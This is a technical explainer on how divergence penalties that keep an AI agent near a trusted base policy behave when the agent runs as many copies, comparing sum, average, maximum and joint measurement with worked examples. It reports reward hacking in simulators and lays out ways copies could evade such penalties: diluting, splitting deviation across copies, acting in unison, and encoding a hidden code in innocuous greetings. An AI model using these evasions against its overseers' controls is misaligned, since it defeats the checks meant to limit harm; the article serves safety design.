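# Divergence penalties for an agent that runs as many copies: sum, average, maximum or joint measurement

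## What is a divergence penalty, and what changes when one agent runs as many copies?

A divergence penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score for behaving differently from a policy its designers already trust. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent could take in a given situation. The trusted policy, called the base policy, may be a language model before any reward-based training, a model that imitates human experts, or an older controller that has worked reasonably well. Training weighs reward against distance from the base policy, so the agent departs from it where the extra reward exceeds the penalty and stays close to it elsewhere.

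Most published work on these penalties covers one agent and one base policy. But an agent is software and can run as many copies, each with its own distance from the base policy. The designer has to combine those distances into a single penalty. Some ways of combining them may heavily penalize a deviation in one copy but only lightly penalize the same deviation when a hundred copies each carry out a small part of it. Whether that happens depends on how the penalty works for a single copy.

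### Why designers keep an agent near a base policy

Designers usually cannot write down everything they want, so they train the agent on a proxy, a reward that only approximates the real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger flow of human drivers. The real goal is a short total commute, and average speed looks like a fair proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. When the researchers optimized average speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, the cars on the ramps stood still, and the score on the real goal fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. With the common kind of divergence penalty (KL, defined below), the same training reached about −1,330, better than the base policy.

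Their explanation is that a proxy is good only over the range of behavior its designer had in mind. Human drivers rarely park on an on-ramp, so nobody checked whether average speed is still a good proxy when they do. A penalty for diverging from the base policy keeps the agent within the range where the proxy still correlates with the goal.

The same device is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human judgments of a language model's answers and then train the language model to score well on it. The training objective is

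expected reward − β · KL(agent ‖ base),

where β is the price of one unit of divergence. Without the second term things go badly. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximizing reward alone unavoidably collapses the language model into a degenerate distribution. With the term in place, the best policy takes the base model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and Perez read this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, where a larger reward model stood in for the true goal, the base policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty 9.16, and training with the KL penalty 16.81.

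If the base policy is poor, penalizing divergence from it limits how good the agent can become, but lowering β gives the agent more room to exploit the proxy's errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this trade-off. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. Its experiments confirm that an ordinary proxy does much worse without the KL term, but the term was unnecessary once the reward model was pessimistic.

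A more worrying objection is that a language model's base policy predicts what trusted people would write, which is not quite the same as being a trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that when the base policy is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted policy, a KL limit no longer reliably controls a sufficiently advanced agent. They concede that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly, though a fine-tuning experiment gave them some evidence that it matters in practice. Everything below assumes the base policy is acceptable, because no rule for combining penalties will help if it isn't.

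### Three measures of distance

Suppose a coding agent either asks before it deletes a user's files or deletes them without asking. The base policy deletes them without asking 10% of the time, and the trained agent does so 40% of the time. P denotes the trained agent's probabilities and Q denotes the base policy's.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the expected log-ratio of the two, averaged over what the agent does:

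KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Here that gives 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.555 − 0.243 = 0.311 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The order of the two policies matters, since averaging over the base policy's behavior instead would give 0.226 nats.

The maximum log-ratio is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the agent makes any outcome more likely. Here, deleting without asking has become four times as likely, so the value is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, here 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

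The measures can disagree about which of two deviations is worse. Let a second agent raise the chance of some rare act from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100:

| Measure | 10% → 40% | 0.01% → 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.311 | 0.036 |
| Maximum log-ratio (nats) | 1.386 | 4.605 |
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0.0099 |

The second agent is much closer to its base policy than the first when measured by KL divergence or total variation, but much further away when measured by the maximum log-ratio, because it has made one outcome a hundred times more likely. KL seems the fairer measure if the rare act is an annoyance, but the maximum log-ratio is probably the better choice if the act is a disaster.

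KL divergence and the maximum log-ratio both belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which are indexed by an order α. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recall in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the value never falls as α grows. It equals KL divergence in the limit α → 1 and the maximum log-ratio as α → ∞. KL therefore never exceeds the maximum log-ratio, so a cap on the maximum log-ratio also caps KL, but not vice versa. Both become infinite if the agent does anything to which the base policy gives probability zero, whereas total variation never exceeds 1. Total variation is useful mainly when harm has a ceiling. If no outcome can cause harm greater than C, the agent's expected harm exceeds the base policy's by at most C times the total variation.

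All three require choosing what counts as an outcome. RLHF usually compares distributions over actions, situation by situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show how this can miss a large change in results, using a simulator where a policy gives insulin to diabetic patients. The proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, and the trained policy gave slightly less of it at each step. Each step stayed close to the base policy, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The best KL penalty on actions left the policy no better than the base policy (−73,400 against −72,600). A KL penalty on the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits brought it to −48,900. The large deviation here consisted of many small ones over time, even though only one agent was running.

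### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The maximum log-ratio gives a simple guarantee for one simple design, the quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* attributes the design to Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among those at random, with the same relative frequencies as the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer built on human behavior acts as a human might in the best-scoring tenth of their attempts. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer of proxy reward over the actions the base policy might take.

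The guarantee takes two steps. First, the kept actions have total probability q under the base policy, and the quantilizer scales them up until they sum to one. Each kept action a therefore has probability Q(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets less than this and a discarded action gets zero. So for every action

P(a) ≤ Q(a) / q,

which is the lemma that Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves. Second, let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

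Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. This factor is 10 when q = 0.1 and 100 when q = 0.01. The result is attractive because it holds even if nobody has specified c or knows that it exists. In the terms of the previous section, a quantilizer's maximum log-ratio is at most ln(1/q), and the second step works for any policy with such a cap, not only quantilizers.

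The cap has to cover every action because the designer does not know where the costs lie. If a policy makes one action a hundred times likelier than the base policy does, and all the cost falls on that action, the policy's expected cost is exactly a hundred times the base policy's, however closely it follows the base policy otherwise. The largest such ratio therefore determines how far the policy's expected cost can exceed the base policy's. This is essentially why quantilizing is the best strategy against an unknown cost of this kind, a result that Carey attributes to Taylor.

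The quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Carey splits the true objective into the reward the agent has been given and a hidden remainder. If the remainder can be a benefit as well as a cost, the base policy may look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and discard the benefits. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, one can subtract that limit from every action's hidden remainder, and the guarantee still holds with a weaker bound. Without such a limit, the guarantee fails.

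Carey also tried quantilizers on three games with altered rewards, and in all three they beat agents that maximized the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the theorem applied. The theorem concerns an ideal quantilizer, and Carey's had to learn their behavior from at most a few thousand demonstrations, so this result is only weak evidence against the theorem, though it suggests that quantilizers can fall short in practice. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a problem that recurs when many copies each quantilize.

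### Why a KL limit promises less

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that KL divergence, which language-model training uses, gives no similar guarantee in general. Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. For any such distribution and any KL limit, however small, some other distribution stays within the limit and has a mean as high as one likes.

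Kwa and colleagues state that an agent can collect enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from its base policy while achieving no more of what its designers wanted. The same construction works for damage. It raises the total probability of outcomes above a high threshold t to c/t, keeping relative probabilities the same among outcomes above t and among those below it. These outcomes above t add at least about c to the mean, because each is larger than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

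For example, suppose the base policy causes damage above t with probability 1/t² for t of at least 1, so its expected damage is 2. Suppose also that the agent raises that probability to 100/t.

| Threshold t | Base probability | Agent's probability | KL (nats) | Maximum log-ratio | Agent's expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 0.128 | 13.8 | about 202 |
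| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 18.4 | about 202 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 23.0 | about 202 |

Expected damage is a hundred times the base policy's in every row, while the KL penalty shrinks toward zero and the maximum log-ratio grows. By the quantilizer's argument, capping the maximum log-ratio at ln 10 would have limited expected damage to 20.

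Kwa and colleagues show that for light-tailed quantities, a bound on the KL divergence also bounds the mean, which returns to the base policy's mean as the divergence goes to zero. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. Scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03. So their theorem about heavy tails probably did not apply to the RLHF of 2024. However, these results are about reward models and are little evidence about damage in the world. Kwa and colleagues note that many real quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

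Later work has mostly kept the penalty and changed the divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, a relative of the Rényi divergence of order 2, whose penalty grows exponentially with the log-ratio, while KL's grows linearly. In their language-model experiment the gain over KL was small (16.94 against 16.81, less than the spread among the KL runs). Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the expected reward when the tail falls off like exp(−t^θ), even if θ is below 1 and the tail counts as heavy. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy rewards that they had artificially stretched to create heavy tails. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and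 then levelled off. The pattern recurred with orders 2 and 4 in a less contrived test, where the extreme rewards came from nonsense strings that exploited the reward model.

Their theorem does not cover power-law tails like the one in the table. For such tails, Hölder's inequality gives a bound at order α only if the cost raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite mean under the base policy. In the table's example, this requires an order above 2. The maximum log-ratio requires only a finite expected cost, but it is the strictest measure of the family.

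### From one copy to many

A copy is one running instance of the agent. Copies may be identical, or the agent or its operator may have changed some of them, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them different instructions. A fork is a copy that shares its parent's history up to some moment and then runs separately. Two forks of the same parent therefore share any deviation that occurred before they split, but may behave very differently afterward.

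Let there be n copies. Write Pᵢ for the distribution of what copy i does, Qᵢ for what the base policy would do in its place, and D for any of the divergences above. Four ways of arriving at one number suggest themselves:

- Average: (1/n) · [ D(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + … + D(Pₙ ‖ Qₙ) ]
- Maximum: the largest of D(P₁ ‖ Q₁), …, D(Pₙ ‖ Qₙ)
- Sum: D(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + … + D(Pₙ ‖ Qₙ)
- Joint measurement: D(P_joint ‖ Q_joint)

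Joint measurement treats the complete list of what all the copies did as a single outcome. If each of 99 copies either acts or refrains, there are 2⁹⁹ possible lists, and P_joint assigns a probability to each. The obvious first choice for Q_joint is n copies of the base policy acting independently, although that choice is debatable when the copies are forks with a shared past.

The sum, average and maximum depend only on the copies' individual frequencies. If two groups have the same individual frequencies, each of these rules gives them the same penalty, even if the copies in one group act independently and those in the other always act in unison. Joint measurement can distinguish the two groups, but it is the hardest of the four to carry out because nobody can estimate 2⁹⁹ probabilities by observing the copies.

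### The example of 99 copies

We can compare the rules using an agent that runs 99 copies. Each copy has one opportunity to commit a harmful act, and a copy that follows the base policy commits it with probability 0.01, independently of the others. If every copy follows the base policy, the expected number of harmful acts is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99. The agent can depart from the base policy in three ways.

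In CONCENTRATED, one copy acts with certainty and the other 98 stay at the base policy, for 1 + 98 × 0.01 = 1.98 expected acts. In SPREAD, every copy still acts independently, but with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, which also gives 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. In COORDINATED, all 99 copies act together with probability 0.01, and otherwise none does. The expected number of acts is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, the same as under the base policy.

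| Case | Chance that a given copy acts | Expected acts | Chance of no act at all | Chance that all 99 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.01 | 0.99 | 37% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ |
| CONCENTRATED | 1 for one copy, 0.01 for 98 | 1.98 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁹⁶ |
| SPREAD | 0.02 | 1.98 | 14% | about 10⁻¹⁶⁸ |
| COORDINATED | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% | 1% |

How bad each case is depends on the kind of harm. Harm is additive when each act does separate damage, so that the total is the sum of what each copy causes alone. The right measure is then the expected number of acts. By this measure, CONCENTRATED and SPREAD are equally bad, because each adds 0.99 expected acts to the base policy's total, and a rule that penalizes SPREAD much less gives the agent a reason to split. COORDINATED is no worse than the base policy by this measure.

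Other harms occur only when enough copies act together. For example, one copy's request may be trivial, but 99 simultaneous requests bring a service down. For a harm that needs all 99 copies, the base policy, CONCENTRATED and SPREAD are all safe for practical purposes, but COORDINATED causes it one time in a hundred. Under COORDINATED, an observer watching any single copy would see it act exactly as often as under the base policy.

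## Is it enough to average the penalties or cap each copy?

Averaging lets the agent reduce its penalty by running more copies that follow the base policy, although it keeps the penalty on the same scale however many copies run. In CONCENTRATED, one copy is certain to commit an act that the base policy commits 1% of the time, so its KL divergence is ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61 nats. The other 98 copies follow the base policy and have zero divergence, so the average over all 99 is 4.61/99 ≈ 0.047 nats.

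The deviating copy does the same harm as it would alone. If a designer caps the average at 0.01 nats, a lone copy cannot deviate like this, but an agent with 461 copies can if the other 460 stay at the base policy. This effect is called dilution below. Switching to another measure of distance does not help much. The deviating copy's maximum log-ratio is also ln 100 and shrinks in the same way when averaged, and its total variation falls from 0.99 to an average of 0.01. Dilution fails only when the base policy gives the act a probability of exactly zero, because an infinite divergence stays infinite after averaging. This exception rarely applies, since language models give some probability to practically any text.

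Dilution also changes what training produces. If the training objective adds up the rewards of all n copies and subtracts β times their average KL divergence, each nat of divergence in one copy lowers the objective by only β/n. The factor exp(reward/β) in the best-policy formula given earlier then becomes exp(n · reward/β). Suppose the harmful act earns a proxy reward of 0.05β and refraining earns nothing. Training would raise a single agent's probability of the act from 1% to about 1.05%. With 99 copies and an averaged penalty, it would raise each copy's probability from 1% to about 59%.

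If the designer also averages the rewards, n cancels and each copy behaves like the single agent. So the problem comes from combining a total reward with an average penalty, or from capping the average. That combination seems easy to build by accident, because finished tasks and revenue add up across copies, while people usually report a group's drift as an average.

### The same arithmetic in language-model training

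The best evidence that this kind of averaging affects training comes from averaging over tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training models to reason. The model writes several answers to each question. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It applies that score to every token in the answer, then divides the answer's total loss by its number of tokens.

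Suppose a wrong answer has a score of −1. Each token has a weight of 1/100 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 1/1,000 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less, and the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. For correct answers, the bias favors shorter ones.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 if an answer contained the correct final result and 0 otherwise. They compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by length or by the standard deviation, and evaluated both on five mathematics benchmarks. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. A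 Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast.

Liu and colleagues found this mistake in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older method. Each divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not call for it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every context has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. They propose dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

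The experiment removed two divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of length. Long wrong answers do not prove the bias by themselves either. On 500 MATH questions, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained this way, averaged 8,206 characters in its wrong answers and 4,965 in its correct ones. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 1,039 and 621, almost the same ratio. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions lead to answers that are longer and more often wrong.

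Two other papers suggest that the bias matters more for output length than for accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than using the same method on correct answers alone, as the bias would predict. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends when it repeated the comparison with the unbiased variant.

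None of this work involves copies of an agent. Liu and colleagues also left out the KL term, so length diluted the penalty for a wrong answer in their experiment, rather than a divergence penalty. The two cases are alike only in that the system can shrink a penalty by increasing the number that divides it.

*TeamTR* (2026) proves a version of this for divergence itself. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole messages equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a cap on the average per token limits the divergence of a whole message only to the cap times the maximum length. With a cap of 0.001 nats and messages of up to 4,000 tokens, a message may diverge by up to 4 nats, close to the 4.61 nats of the deviating copy in CONCENTRATED.

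There are still good practical reasons to average. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes that a summed penalty equals the mean penalty times the length, so a fixed β penalizes long outputs more and may push the model toward short ones. With the mean, one value of β works more consistently across datasets and models. *ARLArena* (2026) lists averaging within each trajectory (the full record of one attempt at a task) as one of the two most common ways to combine token losses, even though it penalizes long incorrect trajectories less. The other averages over all tokens in a batch, which gives long trajectories more total weight.

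A designer who has tuned β on one copy and wants to run a hundred would like averaging for the same reason. Dividing by the number of copies is as harmless as dividing by a fixed context length, provided the number is fixed and the designer sets β with it in mind. If the agent can add copies, however, the division becomes a loophole.

### Charging only for the most deviant copy

Taking the maximum prevents dilution. CONCENTRATED costs 4.61 nats whether 98 or 98,000 other copies stay at the base policy.

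Researchers who train language models disagree about a similar choice. During training, the model that generated a sequence may differ from the updated model that learns from it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives error bounds that depend on the largest KL divergence at any token, so it discards the entire sequence if one token exceeds the limit. Ignoring only that token would not restore the guarantee, because the two models would still differ there. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses the sequence's mean divergence instead, partly because the maximum depends on the single most divergent token and tends to grow with length.

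Both papers aim for stable training, where one odd token among thousands may well not matter. But a copy that behaves oddly matters a great deal if it can do serious damage by itself, which favors penalizing the maximum. The objection about length also applies to the number of copies. If the designer has only noisy estimates of each copy's divergence, the largest of 99 estimates will tend to be too high, and false alarms will become more common as the group grows.

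A larger problem is that a penalty on the maximum depends only on the largest deviation. Once one copy is certain to commit the harmful act, at a divergence of 4.61 nats, the other 98 can become certain too without increasing the penalty. The expected number of harmful acts then rises from 1.98 to 99.

| Case | Expected acts | Average KL (nats) | Largest KL (nats) | Largest maximum log-ratio (nats) |
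|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCENTRATED | 1.98 | 0.047 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| SPREAD | 1.98 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.69 |
| COORDINATED | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 99 copies certain to act | 99 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

A designer can close this gap with a hard cap that no copy may exceed. But SPREAD passes almost any such cap on KL divergence. Each copy raises its probability of acting from 0.01 to 0.02, which costs

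0.02 · ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0139 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.0039 nats.

Any per-copy cap above 0.0039 nats therefore permits SPREAD, even though SPREAD adds 0.99 expected acts, the same number as CONCENTRATED. The deviating copy in CONCENTRATED diverges nearly 1,200 times as much as a copy in SPREAD.

The KL penalty is this small because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability. If the agent doubles the number of copies and halves the extra probability in each, the number of extra acts stays the same while each copy's KL divergence falls to about a quarter. With 9,900 copies, each copy's probability needs to rise only from 1% to 1.01% to produce the same 0.99 extra acts. That is a KL divergence of about 0.0000005 nats per copy, and it is hard to imagine a usable cap that low. The maximum log-ratio shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to the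 change. It would be about 0.01 nats per copy in the larger group, compared with 0.69 in SPREAD.

### When a cap on each copy is enough

Whether SPREAD is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. It doubles the number of harmful acts expected from 99 base copies. If the designer can accept a doubling, a cap on each copy's maximum log-ratio guarantees that additive harm will no more than double.

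The proof extends the quantilizer's guarantee. Let cᵢ(a) be the harm that copy i causes by doing a, and let it never be negative. Suppose no copy makes any act more than 1/q times likelier than the base policy does, so that Pᵢ(a) ≤ Qᵢ(a)/q for every copy and act. Then

expected total harm = Σᵢ Σₐ Pᵢ(a) · cᵢ(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σᵢ Σₐ Qᵢ(a) · cᵢ(a).

The equality follows from linearity of expectation, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the terms are independent. The inequality applies the cap to each copy separately. The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected harm from the same number of base copies. The bound therefore holds even if the copies share a plan or act in unison. SPREAD, with 1/q = 2, exactly reaches its limit of 1.98 expected acts, while COORDINATED, with 1/q = 1, stays at 0.99.

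To limit expected damage, a per-copy cap must apply to the maximum log-ratio rather than the KL divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, 99 copies of the agent could each pass a KL cap of 0.002 nats and still cause a hundred times the expected damage of 99 base copies.

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts, lists her September 2015 post on quantilizers and cost constraints. Taylor considered independent games whose costs add up. Quantilizing each game separately keeps the total expected cost to at most 1/q times the base policy's. The proof is the same whether one agent plays the games in turn or many copies play them at the same time.

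Real copies take many actions, and each action affects what the copy faces next. A Markov decision process models this, with the probabilities of the next state depending only on the current state and the action taken. The guarantee still holds if the designer compares how often policies visit each state. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, possibly with later time counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same for the base policy. If each state causes a fixed harm h(s) ≥ 0, then expected harm is Σ Z(s) · h(s). When Z(s) ≤ Z₀(s)/q in every state, expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The bound is exact if all the harm occurs in a state where Z(s) = Z₀(s)/q.

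A planner can account for this by subtracting a multiple of the largest ratio Z(s)/Z₀(s) from the expected reward. An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, as in ordinary planning, if the process is finite, its model is known and later time is discounted geometrically. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this policy may have to choose actions at random. Carey cites 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues that also analyzed quantilization in multi-step problems. The insulin simulator described earlier shows why the designer should compare visits to states as well as single actions.

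The guarantee for copies assumes that harm is separable, meaning that each copy's contribution to the harm depends only on what that copy does. It also assumes a fixed number of copies. If the agent can increase its copies from 99 to 9,900, the permitted harm grows a hundredfold even though no copy deviates more, so a designer may also have to penalize the number of copies.

Finally, the copies must not change each other's situations. Suppose that under the base policy, copy A leaves a production password in a shared file 1% of the time, and copy B deletes the database half the time when it finds the password. The base pair deletes the database with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Now suppose A leaves the password 2% of the time and B always deletes the database when it finds the password. Each copy has doubled one probability in its own situation, so both satisfy a cap of 1/q = 2, but the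 chance of losing the database is now 0.02, four times as high. A chain of k such copies could multiply the base probability by 2ᵏ.

The designer could avoid this by comparing B's overall frequency of deletions with its frequency in a group where every copy follows the base policy. That comparison reveals the factor of four, but it penalizes B for a situation that A partly created. It also requires knowing how that all-base group would have behaved.

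### When harm needs several copies

The bound also fails for threshold harm, even if the copies don't influence each other. Suppose ten copies independently check a piece of software, and a dangerous fault gets through only if all ten miss it. If each base copy misses the fault 30% of the time, all ten miss it with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 169,000. If each modified copy misses it 60% of the time, the probability is 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. Doubling each copy's chance of missing the fault therefore multiplies the group's chance by 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

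If n independent copies each make their part of a harmful combination 1/q times likelier, the combination becomes (1/q)ⁿ times likelier. This factor grows quickly with n even when q is close to 1. With 99 copies, making each part 10% likelier makes the combination about 12,500 times likelier. A large factor is harmless if the starting probability is small enough. In SPREAD, the chance that all 99 copies act grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹ but is still only about 10⁻¹⁶⁸.

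Lower thresholds are the more realistic danger. The next table gives the chance that at least a certain number of the 99 copies act:

| Acts needed for harm | Base policy | SPREAD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 86% | 1.4 times |
| At least 5 | 0.33% | 4.9% | 15 times |
| At least 10 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 32,000 | about 450 times |

Every copy in SPREAD satisfies a cap of 1/q = 2. If the harm is additive, the group as a whole satisfies it too. But if ten simultaneous acts bring down a service, the group is about 450 times as dangerous as the base copies.

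The same multiplication may help explain MIRI's warning that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose two copies each pick a number between 0 and 1, the base policy picks uniformly, and higher numbers earn more proxy reward. If each copy is a 0.1-quantilizer, it picks from the top tenth, so both numbers always exceed 0.9, compared with 1% of the time under the base policy. If harm occurs exactly when both numbers exceed 0.9, the two quantilizers make it 100 times as likely. A single 0.1-quantilizer that ranked pairs by their sum would make it only 10 times as likely, because its cap would apply to the pair.

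A known difficulty with quantilizers is that individually likely actions can be very unlikely together. Suppose twenty copies each publish a message with one of two equally common greetings. Neither greeting is suspicious, but together the twenty greetings can spell out a 20-digit binary code. Independent base copies would produce any particular code about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If each copy always uses its assigned greeting, it only doubles that greeting's probability, but the code appears every time. If the code is an instruction to another program, all the harm comes from the combination, and the additive bound does not cover it.

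A designer could tighten the cap as the group grows. To keep every combination of acts by 99 independent copies within twice its base probability, each copy's cap would have to be 2^(1/99) ≈ 1.007, so a copy could raise the probability of any act by at most 0.7%. That leaves little room to improve on the base policy, and the tighter cap works only if the copies are independent. COORDINATED would satisfy a cap that allowed no individual deviation, even though all 99 copies act together 1% of the time.

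## Does adding up the penalties stop an agent from splitting a deviation?

Adding up the penalties stops dilution, but whether it also stops splitting depends on the divergence used. With KL divergence, the usual choice, an agent still receives a smaller total penalty when it spreads a deviation over many copies.

Copies that follow the base policy have zero divergence and add nothing to the sum, so the agent gains nothing by running more of them. The sum also penalizes every copy that deviates. Each copy that is certain to commit the harmful act adds 4.61 nats, so if all 99 are certain to act, the sum is about 456 nats, whereas the maximum is 4.61.

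Training improves as well. If the objective adds up both the rewards and the penalties, it becomes

Σᵢ [ rewardᵢ − β · KL(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ) ].

When each copy's reward depends only on its own acts, adding up the penalties creates a separate problem for each copy, so each behaves like a single agent. With the reward from the earlier example, each copy's probability of the harmful act rises only to about 1.05%, compared with 59% under an averaged penalty.

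But an agent may want a certain total amount of deviation and be free to choose which copies carry it out. Suppose it wants 0.99 extra harmful acts, the number that both CONCENTRATED and SPREAD produce. It will look for the way to divide them among its copies that incurs the lowest penalty.

### When splitting is cheaper

Let d be the size of a deviation, measured so that harm is proportional to it. For a single kind of harmful act, d can be the increase in the act's probability. Let f(d) be the penalty on a copy that deviates by d, with f(0) = 0. The total penalty is f(d) if one copy carries out the whole deviation and n · f(d/n) if n copies split it equally.

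Suppose f is convex, so that its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The line from (0, 0) to (d, f(d)) has height f(d)/n at the point d/n. Therefore

f(d/n) ≤ f(d)/n, and so n · f(d/n) ≤ f(d).

Under a convex penalty, splitting a deviation never raises the total penalty, and it lowers the total if the curve bends. Under a concave penalty, splitting raises the total. If f is a straight line, splitting leaves the total unchanged, so the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

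For example, a penalty of d² falls to d²/n when n copies share the deviation. A penalty of d stays at d, and a penalty of √d rises to √n · √d. With 100 copies, the squared penalty drops to a hundredth of what one copy would pay, and the square-root penalty rises tenfold. (Quadratic voting, which charges people the square of the number of votes they cast, is vulnerable to fake identities for the same reason.)

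### Why KL divergence gives a discount

KL divergence is convex, and for small deviations it is nearly a square. Let the base policy commit an act with probability p and let a copy commit it with probability p + d. The copy's KL divergence has one term for acting and one for refraining. Using the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 and dropping everything smaller than d², the terms are

(p + d) · ln(1 + d/p) ≈ d + d²/(2p)

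(1 − p − d) · ln(1 − d/(1 − p)) ≈ −d + d²/(2(1 − p)).

The d and −d cancel, because any probability that acting gains is probability that refraining loses. This leaves

KL ≈ d² / (2p(1 − p)).

If n copies each deviate by d/n, their KL divergences therefore add up to about 1/n of this amount.

Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence does not remove the incentive to split a deviation. *Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2012) does the same expansion for any finite list of outcomes and finds that KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) have the same leading term. In the 99-copy example, averaging over the base policy's behavior would make splitting reduce the penalty even more. The penalty for CONCENTRATED would be infinite, because its deviating copy never refrains, while the penalty for SPREAD would be only 0.31 nats.

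Most other divergences have the same problem. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) describes a large family with the form Σ Q(x) · g(P(x)/Q(x)), where g is a convex function and g(1) = 0. Choosing g(t) = t · ln t gives KL divergence, g(t) = (t − 1)² gives chi-squared divergence, and g(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation. Sason notes that these divergences are known to behave like a multiple of chi-squared when P is close enough to Q.

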